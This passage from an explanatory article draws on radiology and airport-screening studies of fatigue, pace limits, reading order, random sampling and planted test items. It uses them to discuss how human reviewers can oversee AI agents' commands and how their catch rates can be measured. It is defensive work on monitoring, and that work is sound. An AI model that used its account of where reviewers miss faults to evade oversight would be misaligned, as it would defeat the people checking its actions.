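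Even when the reviewer can review only ten actions reliably, the safest policy in the simulation sends her 80, because at her most tired she still stops a fifth of the dangerous actions, while the software stops none of those it allows. The simulation therefore doesn't support a rule against sending reviewers more actions than they can review reliably.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and states that the result follows from this assumption. If reliability didn't fall with load, more review would never let more danger through. The formula also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, however long she rests. The high failure rates partly reflect the test set, which Turan filled with difficult cases and labelled alone.

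### What happens to real reviewers over a session?

In the largest study of real reviewers, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read scans from more than a million women in England. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change significantly as they read scans from 200 women without a break of at least 20 minutes. Their reading time fell from about 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Nearly all of the drop in callbacks came from fewer false alarms.

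The experts may still have tired. If the study's uncertainty range applies evenly across a session, the odds of detecting a cancer could have fallen by as much as a fifth over 200 women. That is a much gentler decline than Turan's, in which even a reviewer with a capacity of 50 drops to 20% reliability by the 90th action.

A Norwegian study of about three million readings, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, did find a small decline, from an estimated 88.7% of cancers caught at the tenth scan in a batch to 87.7% at the 60th. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that in such records, radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later, or higher-risk women may have come earlier in the batch.

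The English experts chose their own pace and breaks. Someone approving an agent's commands often can't, because the agent is waiting for her answer. Her curve might look more like Turan's, but no one has measured it.

### Limits on workload

Security staff at European airports may look at X-ray images for up to 20 minutes without a break. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested this limit over four months at an airport. In the study, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. The two groups detected almost the same share of test items, 85.5% and 85.7%.

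Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at busy times detected 94% of test items at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Their performance held steady when the pace was slower.

Limiting how many items reviewers see per minute therefore seems more useful than limiting how long they review. But Buser and colleagues expected little overall benefit at the airport they studied, where only 15% of images came at a high pace. Differences between screeners mattered far more than pace or time spent screening. The screeners could also stop when they felt tired, so results might have been worse if they had been required to work a full hour.

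Breaks may be worthwhile for other reasons. *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a laboratory study of professional screeners, found that ten-minute breaks reduced distress but made no difference to performance over an hour. In the breast-screening data, however, experts raised more false alarms just after a break, so compulsory breaks could lead to more unnecessary tests.

Slowing reviewers down also means that they read fewer outputs. In the example, suppose reviewers who read 200 outputs a day catch 60% of the faults in them. If a limit reduces this to 160 similar outputs, they must catch 75% of the faults to find the same number. The company could hire more people instead, and the airport evidence suggests that this would help most at the busiest times.

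### Changing the order

In code review, putting a file last made one bug much harder to find, so a company might expect to catch more faults by having a second reviewer read the files in a different order. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this idea in a randomised trial with scans from nearly 1.2 million women. Two experts read every scan. For a randomly chosen half of the batches, they read in opposite orders, so a scan near the end for one expert was near the start for the other.

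Having the experts read in opposite orders made no significant difference to detection. They found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. They also didn't disagree more often with opposite orders, as they should have if each had been catching what the other was too tired to see. The median batch had only 35 women, which may be too few for tiredness to matter, but the later analysis found no clear decline even in longer sessions. The trial reversed the order and didn't test random order, but if detection doesn't depend on a case's position in the batch, randomising won't help either.

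Random order is still useful when a team may not finish its list. If the team reads a sorted list from the top and runs out of time, the same kinds of output go unread every day. Shuffling gives every output the same chance of being read, but it makes urgent cases wait. A company could avoid much of that delay by sending the most urgent outputs first and shuffling only the rest.

Under the mixed policy, it also makes sense to hide from reviewers which outputs came from the random sample. About one in four of the top 150 is faulty, compared with about one in 400 of the others. Reviewers who could tell them apart would have good reason to skim the random ones, and so would probably miss the hidden fault. But hiding the risk scores also removes information that can help reviewers decide what to check. *When Should Humans Step In?* recommends a compromise for decisions made with AI, in which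 people give their own judgement before they see the AI's reasoning.

### Planted test items

The sampling formula needs a catch rate, which a company can't calculate from the faults its reviewers find, because it doesn't know how many they missed. It can estimate the rate by planting outputs it knows are faulty. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command worked this way, and many airports use the same method all the time. Their X-ray machines add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags. A screener who spots an item then learns whether it was a test.

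*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that planted items also make threats less rare, which should help screeners notice them, and give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. But the items don't always look real. In the study, 51 screeners rated 600 test images and judged about a third unrealistic. The proportion was 65% when the machine had added the item to loose things in a tray, where a terrorist would be unlikely to leave a bomb, but only 8% when it had added the item to a bag.

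Screeners may therefore do better on planted items than on real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared 728 screeners' results on about 1.2 million planted items over four years with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on planted items also did better in covert tests, so the scores are useful for comparing people. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower share than for planted items, so the scores may overstate the share of real threats a screener would stop.

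Judging one person also takes many planted items. Buser and colleagues calculated how reliably the scores distinguished good screeners from weak ones, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (no measurement error). Screeners needed an average of 125 items for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. They needed 214 for 0.8, the minimum recommended when a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. The number of items needed rose over the four years as scores approached the maximum and screeners became harder to tell apart. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures.

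If 2% of the 200 daily reviews in the example are planted items, the five reviewers together see four a day. Each reviewer would need about 156 working days to see 125 and more than a year to see 214. The company can judge the team as a whole much sooner. After 30 days it has 120 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within roughly eight percentage points. Planting items uses four reviews a day, plus the time needed to make them convincing and to ensure that nobody acts on them as if they were real.

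Buser and colleagues still think airports need covert tests. Screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no test item. Covert tests also cover the rest of the job, such as searching bags by hand. A similar test for AI review would send a faulty output through the whole process to see whether its risk score gets it selected for review and whether a reviewer catches it.

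Planted items can only test for faults someone has thought of, so they would not reveal the hidden fault in the example. Once reviewers find one case through random review, the company can plant similar ones and measure how often reviewers miss them.
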